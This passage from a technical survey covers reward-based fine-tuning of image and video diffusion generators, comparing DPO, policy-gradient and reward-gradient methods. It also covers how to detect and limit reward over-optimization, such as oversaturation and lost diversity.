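$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid c)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

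Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid c)$ is the probability of output $y$ for prompt $c$ under the generator in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the original generator, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training responds to a given change in those probabilities. At the start, the two generators are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. A diffusion model can't easily calculate the probability of a finished image, so developers use a substitute based on how well the model removes noise from each output.

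The reward model runs only while the developer labels the pairs, so it takes up no memory during training. But the basic loss treats a trivial difference between scores the same as a large one. VideoDPO ranks several videos per prompt with an automatic score for visual quality and prompt match, then gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in score.

How developers make the pairs also matters for video. Two clips that start from different noise often have very different amounts of motion, and people tend to choose the slower one because it has fewer visible errors. DenseDPO, another method in the survey, adds noise to a real video and has the generator restore it twice, so both clips have similar motion. Encoder rewards may need the same precaution, since an image reward averaged over frames does not directly reward movement.

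### Policy gradients

A policy gradient finds a direction for improvement by trying random variations and making the successful ones more likely.

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) gets these variations from the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each step. If $\mu_\theta$ is the next image before the sampler adds the noise, and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level, then the step has a known probability:

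$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

*Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) describes how DDPO weights the gradient of every step by the reward of the finished image. For $K$ images, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x_0^k, c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}^k \mid x_t^k, c)$$

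A training step in this direction moves $\mu_\theta$ toward the random choices that led to high rewards.

Flow-matching generators normally add no noise after the starting noise, so there are no random choices to reinforce. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO solve this by switching to an equivalent sampler that does add noise. According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DanceGRPO used HPS v2.1 and CLIP as rewards. Flow-GRPO used PickScore and GenEval, a rule-based check of objects, counts, colours and positions.

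Both methods compare each image with others for the same prompt. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) gives the advantage of image $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four images have PickScores of 20, 21, 22 and 25. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the best image has an advantage of

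$$A_4 = \frac{25 - 22}{1.87} = 1.60$$

The other three images have advantages of −1.07, −0.53 and 0. Training makes the steps that produced the fourth image more likely and those that produced the first two less likely. The third image has no direct effect on training.

The developer can use one batch of images for several updates, but the generator changes with each update, so the batch becomes less representative. The usual remedy is clipping. If $\rho_t$ is the new probability of a step divided by its old one, the objective that *GARDO* (2025) prints contains, for each step,

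$$\min\left(\rho_t A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of 1.60, this term stops growing once the step is 20% more likely than before. A separate penalty helps keep the generator close to its original version. GRPO normally discards the images after these updates. *OP-GRPO* (2026) identifies this as a major reason GRPO needs so much compute and proposes reusing old images.

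Another weakness is that every step in generating an image gets the same advantage, including steps that made the image worse. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) estimates that close to half of the individual updates may work against the reward. The useful parts of the updates add up over many images, but the random parts slow training and can arbitrarily change the images' style.

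Their alternative starts two images from the same noise and adds small random differences along the way. If the images are $x$ and $\hat x$, training moves the generator in the direction

$$\left(R(\hat x) - R(x)\right)(\hat x - x)$$

which always points from the lower-scoring image to the higher-scoring one. This approximates a reward gradient without differentiating the reward. McAllister and colleagues report that it learned faster than Flow-GRPO and reached higher rewards.

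### ReFL

Reward gradients are a more direct way to find that direction. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the reward. For a 512 by 512 colour image, it has 786,432 entries, while a policy gradient uses a single number for the whole image.

The second factor causes practical problems because the generator's weights act at every step of sampling. Differentiating through the whole loop requires keeping intermediate results from each step in memory. The derivatives from each step also multiply, so if each of 25 steps enlarges the gradient by 20%, the gradient grows by a factor of $1.2^{25}$, or about 95. Methods for training on reward gradients therefore differ mainly in which steps they differentiate through.

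Xu and colleagues introduced reward feedback learning (ReFL) along with ImageReward. Each round of training has four stages:

1. Update the generator on its original noise-prediction loss, using real images with captions.
2. Start from noise and run the sampler without tracking derivatives until a randomly chosen late step, between steps 30 and 40 of 40.
3. Run that step with derivatives and jump straight to an estimate $\hat x_0$ of the finished image.
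4. Decode the estimate into pixels, score it with ImageReward and use the gradient to update the generator.

The late start is based on a test of when the reward becomes informative. Up to step 15, the estimated images all scored low. Good ones began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. Xu and colleagues chose a random step after step 30 because training only the last step was very unstable. They kept the original loss to steady training and prevent rapid overfitting.

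The reward loss has the form

$$L_{\text{reward}} = \lambda \max(0,\; \tau - r(\hat x_0, c))$$

The function stops pushing the reward up once the reward reaches the threshold $\tau$. The ImageReward paper omits the minus sign, and the function as printed there would push the reward down. The version here follows the later description in *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and uses the original weight, $\lambda = 0.001$.

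Xu and colleagues compared ReFL with three other ways of using ImageReward to train Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often people preferred each trained version to the original on real user prompts.

| Training method | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% |
| Dataset filtering, which labels poor images as "weird" in their captions | 55.2% |
| RAFT, which trains on high-scoring generated images, after one round | 49.9% |
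| RAFT, after three rounds | 21.0% |
| Reward weighting, which gives good images more weight in the loss | 39.5% |

ReFL's advantage is modest, but it was measured by human judgments rather than by the reward. RAFT got much worse when repeated, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The comparison doesn't include a policy-gradient method or DPO.

### VADER

Prabhudesai and colleagues' VADER applies reward gradients to video. It runs the whole sampling loop and scores the finished clip, then uses truncated backpropagation, which passes the gradient back through only the last $K$ steps. The generator's predictions at earlier steps count as constants. The update is

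$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta R(x_0, c)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The paper's pseudocode prints a minus sign here, but that would lower the reward, and the stated aim is to maximize it.

Prabhudesai and colleagues used $K = 1$ and found the results competitive with longer backpropagation. Xu and colleagues had found that training the last step alone was unstable, so the outcome probably depends on other details. The results may differ because VADER trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), which limits how much the generator can change.

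Memory is a bigger problem for video than for images. VADER saves memory by decoding and scoring only a random subset of frames, which gives an unbiased estimate of a reward averaged over all frames, and by recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them. Training took about 12 hours on two 48 GB graphics cards, and the code can run on a single 16 GB card.

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared VADER with DDPO and DPO, using the reward to label DPO's pairs. The table shows the average rewards on prompts outside the training set.

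| Training method | Aesthetic score | HPS v2 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.49 | 0.24 |
| DDPO | 4.52 | 0.23 |
| DPO | 4.41 | 0.24 |
| VADER | 7.12 | 0.32 |

Each column gives the reward that the generator was trained to increase. The results on new prompts show that the gain carries over to other subjects, but not that the videos are better. DDPO and DPO barely changed the reward, so the comparison is mainly evidence that VADER learns faster. VADER started to level off within 12 GPU-hours, and the comparison doesn't show what the other two would reach with much more training or better settings.

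In a separate human study, people compared videos from ModelScope before and after VADER trained it on the HPS reward. They preferred the trained model's videos for fidelity in 79% of 100 comparisons and for prompt match in 61%. This supports training on the reward, but it doesn't show that people prefer videos from models trained with reward gradients to those from models trained with DDPO or DPO.

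VADER's lead over DDPO after 100 training steps grew with video resolution. This makes sense because a larger video gives the reward gradient more entries, while DDPO still gets one number per video. Prabhudesai and colleagues thought the advantage mattered less for images, since methods without reward gradients could already finish training within 24 hours.

### Newer comparisons on images

Later methods also send gradients to early sampling steps, which largely determine an image's layout. ReFL and VADER leave these steps out. Liang and colleagues' LeapAlign generates an image normally, picks two random times $k > j$ from the process, and replaces the long path with two jumps:

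$$\hat x_j = x_k - (k-j)\,v_\theta(x_k), \qquad \hat x_0 = x_j - j\,v_\theta(x_j)$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the direction that a flow-matching generator predicts. LeapAlign computes the reward on the real finished image but passes the gradient through the two jumps, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of sampling steps. It also scales down the part of the gradient that passes through both jumps, because that part can become very large.

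In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained three image generators with HPS v2.1 and also measured the results with other scorers. Their own methods run the sampler without computing derivatives, save the intermediate results, and then repeat only a few steps with derivatives. The table shows some results for FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator.

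| Training method | HPS v2.1 (the training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 22.59 | 1.01 | 63.3 |
| ReFL | 0.393 | 23.69 | 1.39 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.390 | 23.63 | 1.39 | 68.3 |
| LeapAlign | 0.406 | 23.62 | 1.44 | 67.4 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange (Wang and colleagues) | 0.413 | 23.78 | 1.49 | 69.9 |

These results are more convincing than a rise in the training reward alone. PickScore and ImageReward may share some of HPS v2.1's biases, but the score on GenEval, which checks for specific image contents, also improved. But a higher training reward didn't always come with higher scores on the other metrics. LeapAlign scored higher than ReFL on HPS v2.1 but slightly lower on PickScore, and DRaFT-LV had the lowest HPS v2.1 score of the trained versions but the second-highest GenEval score.

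ReFL, the simplest method, achieved about 80% of the largest gain in HPS v2.1, so it is still a reasonable starting point. DRaFT-LV did about as well on that measure by training only the last step and averaging the gradient over several noisy versions of the image. The instability that Xu and colleagues found is evidently avoidable.

The comparison includes no policy-gradient method, but Liang and colleagues compared LeapAlign with GRPO-based methods, including DanceGRPO, when training FLUX. They report better results for LeapAlign on HPS v2.1, HPSv3, PickScore, ImageReward, GenEval and a VLM-based scorer. This is direct evidence in favour of reward gradients for images, but all the measures are automatic. Policy-gradient methods are also improving, as McAllister and colleagues' results show.

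Some newer methods combine the two approaches. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) trains with a policy gradient, but uses gradients from PickScore and ImageReward to estimate which regions of the image matter most for the reward. In one experiment, the only reward was GenEval, which has no usable derivative. An encoder can therefore help direct training even when its score isn't part of the reward.

Reward gradients can now come from large models as well as small encoders. *Kandinsky 5.0* passes gradients from a VLM with 7 billion parameters through the last 10 sampling steps. The reward is the probability that the VLM answers "Yes" when asked whether the generated image is better than a real one for the same prompt. This probability is differentiable because the answer is a single token. Training also penalizes differences between the generator's predictions and those of the original generator. To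 reduce the computation that large reward models require, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a reward model that scores the compressed image directly, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the decoder.

### Guidance during sampling

Guidance uses the reward gradient to change an output while the generator is making it. The aim is to sample from a distribution that favours high rewards:

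$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda R(x)}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the reward affects the probability of each output. With $\lambda = 1$, raising an output's reward by one unit makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to others.

At each step, a diffusion model's noise prediction gives a direction toward more probable outputs, written here as $s(x_t)$. Guidance adds a second direction, toward higher reward, and the sampler follows the sum $s^*(x_t)$:

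$$s^*(x_t) \approx s(x_t) + \lambda\,\frac{\partial R(\hat x_0)}{\partial x_t}$$

This is an approximation because it uses the reward of the average finished output, $\hat x_0$. The exact formula averages $e^{\lambda R}$ over all the outputs that $x_t$ could still become. Suppose a ball could still end up on the left or the right of the frame. The average has a faint ball on each side, and its reward may be a poor estimate of the reward for either real outcome.

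Guidance is also slow, because each guided step needs a gradient through the reward and the generator. In WMReward, Yuan and colleagues' method based on V-JEPA 2, guided sampling took about five times as long as normal sampling. It used twice as much memory with MAGI-1 and 4.3 times as much with vLDM.

The benefits were small. The table shows PhysicsIQ scores with 16 candidates wherever selection was used.

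| Generator and starting point | Neither | Guidance | Best-of-16 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM, from an image | 27.76 | 27.88 | 32.90 | 33.44 |
| MAGI-1, from an image | 29.77 | 29.77 | 36.56 | 36.28 |
| MAGI-1, from video | 55.22 | 55.02 | 60.34 | 62.00 |

Guidance alone had almost no effect. It helped in two of the three cases when added to best-of-16, but the combination takes about as long as generating 80 unguided videos. For vLDM, unguided best-of-4 took less time than a single guided video and scored higher (31.87 versus 27.88). Generating more candidates is therefore a better first step than adding guidance, at least with this reward.

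### Choosing a method

Best-of-N is the natural first choice for a new reward because it takes little work to set up and people can inspect the selected outputs before anyone pays for training. It also suits generators that developers can use only through an online interface, and occasional jobs where quality matters more than speed.

Training takes less compute than best-of-n sampling when the developer needs many outputs. Suppose a video takes one minute to generate on one GPU. Best-of-16 then adds 15 minutes to every video, while VADER's training run takes about 24 GPU-hours once. If both methods bring a similar improvement, and ignoring differences between GPUs, training uses less compute after about 96 videos.

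Reward gradients are probably the best choice for training an image or video generator if the reward is differentiable and the developer has access to the generator's weights. There is good evidence that they train quickly, but studies in which people compare the results with those of policy gradients are still missing. Faster training also means the generator starts exploiting errors in the reward sooner, so people need to check these runs often.

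Policy gradients remain the better option when the reward includes a rule, a human rating or a scorer that returns a number but no gradient. They also suit language models, whose discrete tokens make reward gradients hard to use. DPO is convenient when the developer already has labelled pairs or can't keep the reward model in memory during training. Its poor result in the VADER comparison is weak evidence against it, because DDPO hardly improved there either.

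## Detecting and limiting over-optimization

A reward that predicts choices between ordinary outputs well can still fail under optimization, because its rare errors become common. During training, this can happen quite suddenly. Suppose training moves the generator toward the distribution $p(x)e^{\lambda R(x)}$, the same target as in guidance. Suppose also that all outputs are equally good, but one in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it an extra point of reward. The share of flawed outputs after training is

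$$\frac{0.001\,e^{\lambda}}{0.999 + 0.001\,e^{\lambda}}$$

The flaw appears in 0.3% of outputs at $\lambda = 1$, 13% at $\lambda = 5$ and 96% at $\lambda = 10$. A developer may therefore see almost nothing wrong for a long time and then find the flaw in nearly every output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw a collapse of this kind in *Pref-GRPO* when they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2. At around step 160, the images became severely oversaturated while the reward kept rising.

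### Signs in images

Colour drift is often the easiest sign of over-optimization to spot, and its direction depends on the reward. HPS v2 tends to push images toward saturated colours, but when Wang and colleagues trained on UnifiedReward, a reward model built from a VLM, the images became unnaturally dark.

Objects may also become misshapen. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards and found that its images contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The rewards did little to discourage such faults. On 202 pairs, each containing one image with visible faults and one without, HPS v2 scored the better image higher 53% of the time, the aesthetic predictor 42% and ImageReward 68%.

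With over-optimization, images for the same prompt may become more alike. In *ReNFT*, Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that training on PickScore led to a recurring colour tone, crowded compositions and many pictures of a single woman. The generator eventually made nearly the same image from different starting noise. Training on GenEval produced plain white backgrounds for counting prompts, probably because objects are easier to count against them.

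The most direct evidence of over-optimization is a reward that rises while human ratings fall. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), training Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore with Flow-GRPO raised the score from 21.70 to 22.82, but human raters rated image quality lower than before.

Other automatic scores can fail to detect over-optimization if they share the reward model's biases. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on PickScore. As PickScore rose, the aesthetic predictor's score also rose, from 6.56 to 6.92. But GenEval's score for colours, which comes from an object detector and doesn't measure beauty, fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

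### Why detailed images can get low scores

A more specific cause of lost detail may be that rewards built from CLIP and BLIP give lower scores to richly detailed images, as Ba and colleagues reported at ICCV 2025. They used language models to add suitable details of style and setting to 800 short prompts, then generated images from both versions with six generators. For every generator, CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPS v2 and PickScore all gave the detailed images lower average scores. The aesthetic predictor, which does not use the prompt, gave them higher scores.

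The drops were often small. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the average PickScore fell from 22.03 to 22.01, a gap that corresponds to a predicted preference of 50.5% for the plainer image. But a small bias can matter in training if it is in the same direction for most prompts.

Ba and colleagues explain the bias in terms of information. An image $v$ contains some information that it shares with the prompt $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and some that the prompt doesn't mention, $I(v|t)$. They approximate CLIP's score as

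$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\left(I(v;t) + I(v|t)\right)}}$$

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and two images express all of it. If the plain image has 5 further units, its score is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 0.67$. If the detailed image has 12 further units, its score is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 16} = 0.50$, so the extra detail lowers the score. The formula is closer to an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP's training doesn't make cosine similarity equal to this ratio. But it fits CLIP's task of matching images to short captions, where detail that the caption doesn't mention is of little use.

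#### The ICT score

The proposed remedy is the image-contained-text (ICT) score, which is meant to stop changing once an image expresses the whole prompt. Its training labels are based on a capped CLIP similarity:

$$C(v,t) = \min\left(\frac{\text{CLIP}(v,t)}{\theta},\, 1\right)$$

If the threshold $\theta$ were 0.30, images with similarities of 0.31 and 0.36 would both get a label of 1, and an image with 0.24 would get 0.8.

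Ba and colleagues collected 360,000 sets of three images. Two images in each set came from a Pick-a-Pic comparison, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made the third from a more detailed prompt. They always labeled the third image 1 and labeled the other two with their capped similarities, never giving the rejected image a higher label than the preferred one. They fine-tuned CLIP-H to predict these labels, then trained a second model, HP, to rank the three images without using the prompt. The combined reward, ICT-HP, is the product of the two scores.

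| Reward model | Ranks the image people preferred above the rejected one | Ranks the detailed image above the preferred one |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| ICT | 64.7% | 100% |
| ICT-HP | 66.4% | 100% |

The paper reports that ICT-HP's average accuracy is almost 10 points higher than PickScore's, but PickScore is well ahead in the first column, the only one that contains human choices. For the other columns, the researchers assumed that the detailed image was the best of the three. One recent generator made all of the detailed images, so a perfect score may mean that the model learned to recognize that generator's style.

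The user study is better evidence. Ten people compared images for 300 prompts, and they preferred the generator trained on ICT-HP to the original 67.3% of the time and to one trained on PickScore 71.4% of the time. They preferred the generator trained on ICT alone to the original only 56.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the one trained on HP alone, so most of the improvement seems to come from HP, which does not use the prompt. Some of the improvement may be specific to this experiment, because the trained generator is a faster version of the one that made the detailed images.

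### Retraining the reward in Adv-GRPO

Mao and colleagues also noticed that existing rewards gave low scores to many good images. Their method, Adv-GRPO, updates the reward model while the generator trains. They used Qwen-Image, another generator, to make eight reference images per prompt. They then trained SD3 using GRPO, with PickScore as the reward model and groups of 16 images.

The method compares the average reward of SD3's images with that of the references. If SD3's average is higher, the method treats this as a sign of reward hacking and fine-tunes the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder. The loss is

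$$L = -\log R(x_{\text{ref}}) - \log\left(1 - R(x_{\text{gen}})\right)$$

which is low when the reward $R$ is close to 1 for a reference image and close to 0 for a generated one. The reward model therefore becomes a discriminator, a network that learns to tell two sources of images apart. If SD3 finds a flaw that PickScore overrates, the next update lowers the score of images with that flaw, so exploiting it stops paying off.

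#### The DINOv2 version

The second version drops PickScore and trains a small head $h$ on frozen DINOv2 features. The head scores the summary vector $f_{\text{cls}}$ and a random sample of $n$ patch vectors $f_j$:

$$R(x) = 0.7\,h(f_{\text{cls}}) + 0.3\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_j h(f_j)$$

The first term covers the overall content and structure of the image, and the second covers local texture and detail. The head is trained with a hinge loss, which is zero for references that score above 1 and generated images that score below −1. The head is updated ten times for each generator update.

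#### What the human raters found

Twelve expert raters compared images from different methods. The table in the paper's results section lists the win rates for the PickScore and DINOv2 versions.

| Reward used in Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Question | Win rate for Adv-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
| Retrained PickScore | SD3 before training | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
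| DINOv2 head | SD3 before training | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINOv2 head | Flow-GRPO on DINO similarity | Quality | 66.3% |
| DINOv2 head | Flow-GRPO on DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINOv2 head | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |

The main text and the appendix give different numbers of judgments. With 100 prompts per comparison, the sampling error is at most about 5 points, so all of these leads are clear.

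Retraining PickScore reduced the damage and barely lowered the reward, with a final PickScore of 22.78, compared with 22.82 for Flow-GRPO. But Mao and colleagues report that training on PickScore still tended to lower image quality relative to the original SD3.

The DINOv2 version improved on SD3 in aesthetics, quality and prompt match. Its PickScore was only 21.90, but raters preferred its image quality 93.5% of the time over that of the generator that scored 22.82. A developer who relied on PickScore would have chosen the generator whose image quality raters liked less.

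#### The dependence on reference images

The DINOv2 head rewards images for resembling the references, whatever the references look like. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, SD3 learned to draw anime. When the references come from Qwen-Image, another generator, SD3 will probably pick up some of that model's tendencies and faults too. The head also doesn't receive the prompt, so the rise in SD3's GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69 probably reflects the better-formed objects in the references.

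The method did more than copy the reference images, though. People preferred the DINOv2 version to ordinary fine-tuning on those images in over 70% of comparisons, for both quality and aesthetics. A small reference set may be enough, since 200 images gave the same DINO similarity as the full set. But a developer whose generator is already among the best may have no better generator to learn from.

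It is also unclear how well the retraining trigger detects reward hacking. According to the appendix, SD3's images outscored the references throughout training. If this includes the PickScore version, the condition for retraining always held, so the trigger couldn't distinguish the start of reward hacking from normal training.

#### Real photographs as references

Real photographs avoid the need for another generator. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained a linear head on frozen DINOv2 features to tell ImageNet photographs from a generator's images. If $q(x)$ is the probability of an image among the photographs and $p(x)$ its probability under the generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $D(x) = q(x)/(q(x)+p(x))$. The reward is

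$$R(x) = \log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the target distribution $p(x)e^{R(x)}$ is exactly $q(x)$. In practice, the reward can correct only differences that DINOv2's features capture.

For one generator, SiT, this training lowered FID from 9.38 to 2.62 without guidance. Four human-preference rewards also rose, although none was used in the training. The experiments used class labels instead of text prompts, and these rewards instead of human raters.

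The head stays fixed while the generator trains, so the generator can still exploit it. Results were best with $\lambda$ between about 5 and 10. Variety fell at 20, and the generator collapsed at 40. A discriminator trained without DINOv2's pretraining was 95% accurate at telling photographs from generated images but made the worst reward. It may have relied on traces that people can't see, which would make it a poor guide to quality.

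### What other remedies cost

A penalty for diverging from the base model reduces reward hacking but can prevent most of the improvement. In Mao and colleagues' tests, Flow-GRPO raised PickScore by 1.12 without the penalty and by only 0.14 with it. They found the penalty hard to tune because a weak one doesn't prevent hacking.

The penalty helps preserve variety. In *AR-GRPO*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained LlamaGen, which generates images token by token, on a mix of rewards including CLIP and HPS v2. They measured recall, roughly the share of the variety in real images that the generator can reproduce. Recall fell from 0.46 to 0.32 without the penalty and to 0.40 with it. But in their main experiments, which used the penalty, quality still got worse late in training while the reward rose.

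One way to limit over-optimization is to stop training early. One study used the generator from step 100 for class labels and step 300 for text prompts. Early stopping needs no change to the training method, but developers have to check the outputs often and give up any further gains. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) criticizes early stopping for not addressing the cause of over-optimization. A number of steps that is safe for one reward and generator may also be far too many for another pair.

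Truncating gradients, as VADER does, offers little protection against a bad reward. Ba and colleagues passed the gradient of a plain CLIP reward through only the last three of eight steps, and the generator still collapsed, with its GenEval score falling from 0.69 to 0.13.

Coarser reward values are meant to remove the incentive to chase tiny increases. Yuan and colleagues mapped the CLIP and HPS v2 scores to three values: 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A small rise in the original score doesn't change the mapped value unless it crosses a boundary, which adds 0.5. But they also kept the continuous scores in the reward, so small gains were still rewarded. They didn't test the effect of the coarser values separately. Rounded scores have no useful derivative, so developers can't train on them with reward gradients.

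Combining several rewards can help if they have different weaknesses. Adding another metric to BLEURT prevented the "universal" translations that came from training on BLEURT alone. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that adding an object detector to HPS v2 made training more stable. The images were still oversaturated and malformed, however, because neither reward penalized those faults.

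The paper adds ArtifactReward, which uses a VLM to judge whether an image has unrealistic faults. Finding a good prompt for the VLM took only about 200 labelled images. Training the larger Janus-Pro model on HPS v2 lowered GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.55 to 0.47, but with ArtifactReward added, the rating rose to 0.66. The aesthetic rating was lower with ArtifactReward (0.58) than without it (0.65), perhaps because the colours were less vivid. Running a VLM on every image is also slower than using an encoder reward alone.

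Another option is to replace scores with win rates. GRPO can turn trivial score differences into large advantages, and Wang and colleagues blame this for much of the reward hacking they saw. Their method, Pref-GRPO, compares every pair of images in a group and rewards each image by its win rate. For groups of eight, this raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

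Win rates don't fully solve the problem, because GRPO rescales them too. In a group of eight without ties, the best image gets an advantage of 1.53 however small its lead. With ordinary scores, a single outlier can get up to 2.65. Win rates therefore limit the influence of extreme scores, but not of a ranking based on noise. Consistent with this, converting UnifiedReward's scores to win rates reduced the drift toward dark images, but raised the score on a prompt-following test only from 63.6 to 64.3. A reward model designed for pairwise comparison raised it to 69.5.

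### Repairing lost diversity

Bao and colleagues' ReNFT is meant to restore variety that training has removed. It assumes that the generator can still make the missing kinds of images but now rarely does. For each prompt, it generates two images from the same starting noise. For the first, the original generator takes every third step and the trained generator takes the rest. For the second, the trained generator takes every step, but every third one without the prompt, which brings out the biases it learned in training. The original reward ranks the two images, and training moves the generator toward the higher-ranked image and away from the lower-ranked one. With PickScore, the method also ensures that at least half of the higher-ranked images are ones made with the original generator's help.

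The table compares the generator before reward training, after reward training, and after 50 steps of repair. Diversity is the average DreamSim distance between images generated from the same prompt.

| Generator | PickScore | Diversity, PickScore training | GenEval | Diversity, GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 21.73 | 0.242 | 0.654 | 0.339 |
| After reward training | 23.51 | 0.119 | 0.946 | 0.149 |
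| After repair | 23.26 | 0.189 | 0.937 | 0.231 |

Bao and colleagues report that the repair kept 98.9% of the PickScore, but this is generous because the original generator already scored 21.73. The repair kept 86% of the gain from training and recovered 57% of the lost diversity. For GenEval, the figures were 97% and 43%. This is a good trade if the measures reflect what people notice, but the main results include no human ratings. With PickScore, diversity peaked at around step 35 and then began to fall again, so the repair also needs a stopping point.

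### A monitoring procedure

None of these papers tests a complete procedure for catching over-optimization, but their methods suggest one. The thresholds below are illustrative.

1. **Choose a reward to keep out of training.** It should use a different encoder and different data from the training reward. For training on PickScore, ImageReward is a better choice than HPS v2, which also starts from CLIP-H. GenEval adds a check that doesn't depend on taste.
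2. **Save a baseline.** Choose 100 prompts and 12 starting noises for each, and keep the original generator's images. Use the same prompts and noises at every later check.
3. **Run automatic checks every 25 to 50 steps.** Record the training reward, the held-out scores, and average brightness and saturation. Measure diversity as Bao and colleagues did, by averaging the distances between the 66 possible pairs of images for each prompt and then averaging over prompts.
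4. **Get regular human comparisons.** Show people images from the new version and the last accepted one, in random order and without labels. Ask about image quality, prompt match and aesthetics separately, because a gain in one can hide a loss in another. Also compare the new version with the original generator, so that a series of small losses doesn't go unnoticed.
5. **Set the stopping rule before training.** With 200 independent comparisons, the sampling error is about 3.5 points. Stop and return to the last accepted version if the new one wins less than 43% on any question, which is two sampling errors below an even split. Pause for an extra human comparison if a held-out score falls twice in a row or diversity drops by more than 20% from the baseline.

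When the human comparisons conflict with the automatic scores, developers should trust the human comparisons. Developers of video generators should also track the amount of movement and check prompt match closely, since selection with WMReward made prompt match worse. For text, counting repeated outputs is an easy check that would have exposed the repeated hotel sentences in the BLEURT case.

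## Choosing between an encoder, a vision-language model and the generator itself

If an encoder reward is too weak, the main alternatives are a VLM and a reward model made from the generator's own network. Both do better than CLIP-based rewards on images from recent generators. Their lead shrinks or disappears on tests that don't resemble their training data, and both take more compute to train.

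### What CLIP-style encoders miss

CLIP is weak on counts and spatial relations, and it ignores anything after the first 76 tokens of a prompt. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of reward matters when it steers a generator. Stable Diffusion XL generated four images in parallel for each prompt, and during sampling the method replaced low-scoring images with copies of high-scoring ones. The table shows the GenEval results. LLaVA-Reward is the team's own reward model, built from a VLM.

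| Reward | Counting | Position | Attributes of objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.215 | 0.563 |
| CLIPScore | 0.519 | 0.078 | 0.238 | 0.592 |
| ImageReward | 0.581 | 0.177 | 0.280 | 0.627 |
| LLaVA-Reward | 0.672 | 0.162 | 0.313 | 0.645 |

CLIP similarity improved counting but made positions worse. ImageReward, which uses BLIP's cross-attention, achieved more than three quarters of the VLM's overall gain. With the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, no reward raised the position score above 0.11, probably because the generator almost never produced the right layout.

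*DRM* makes the other complaint, that CLIP's vectors lose visual detail. Two papers that used similar preference data allow an indirect test of this. On the HPDv3 test set, Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP-H reached 63.5%, and a diffusion network that the DRM team trained from random weights reached 63.0% after three passes through its data. CLIP's pretraining apparently gave almost no advantage on these newer images, although it added 12 points on the older HPD v2 (82.3% against 70.1%). Unsuitable training settings for CLIP could also explain part of its weak result on HPDv3.

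### HPSv3

HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. The VLM processes the image and the prompt together, and a reward head turns its output into a score. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on 48 A800 GPUs, making two passes through 1.5 million pairs. Training PickScore took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

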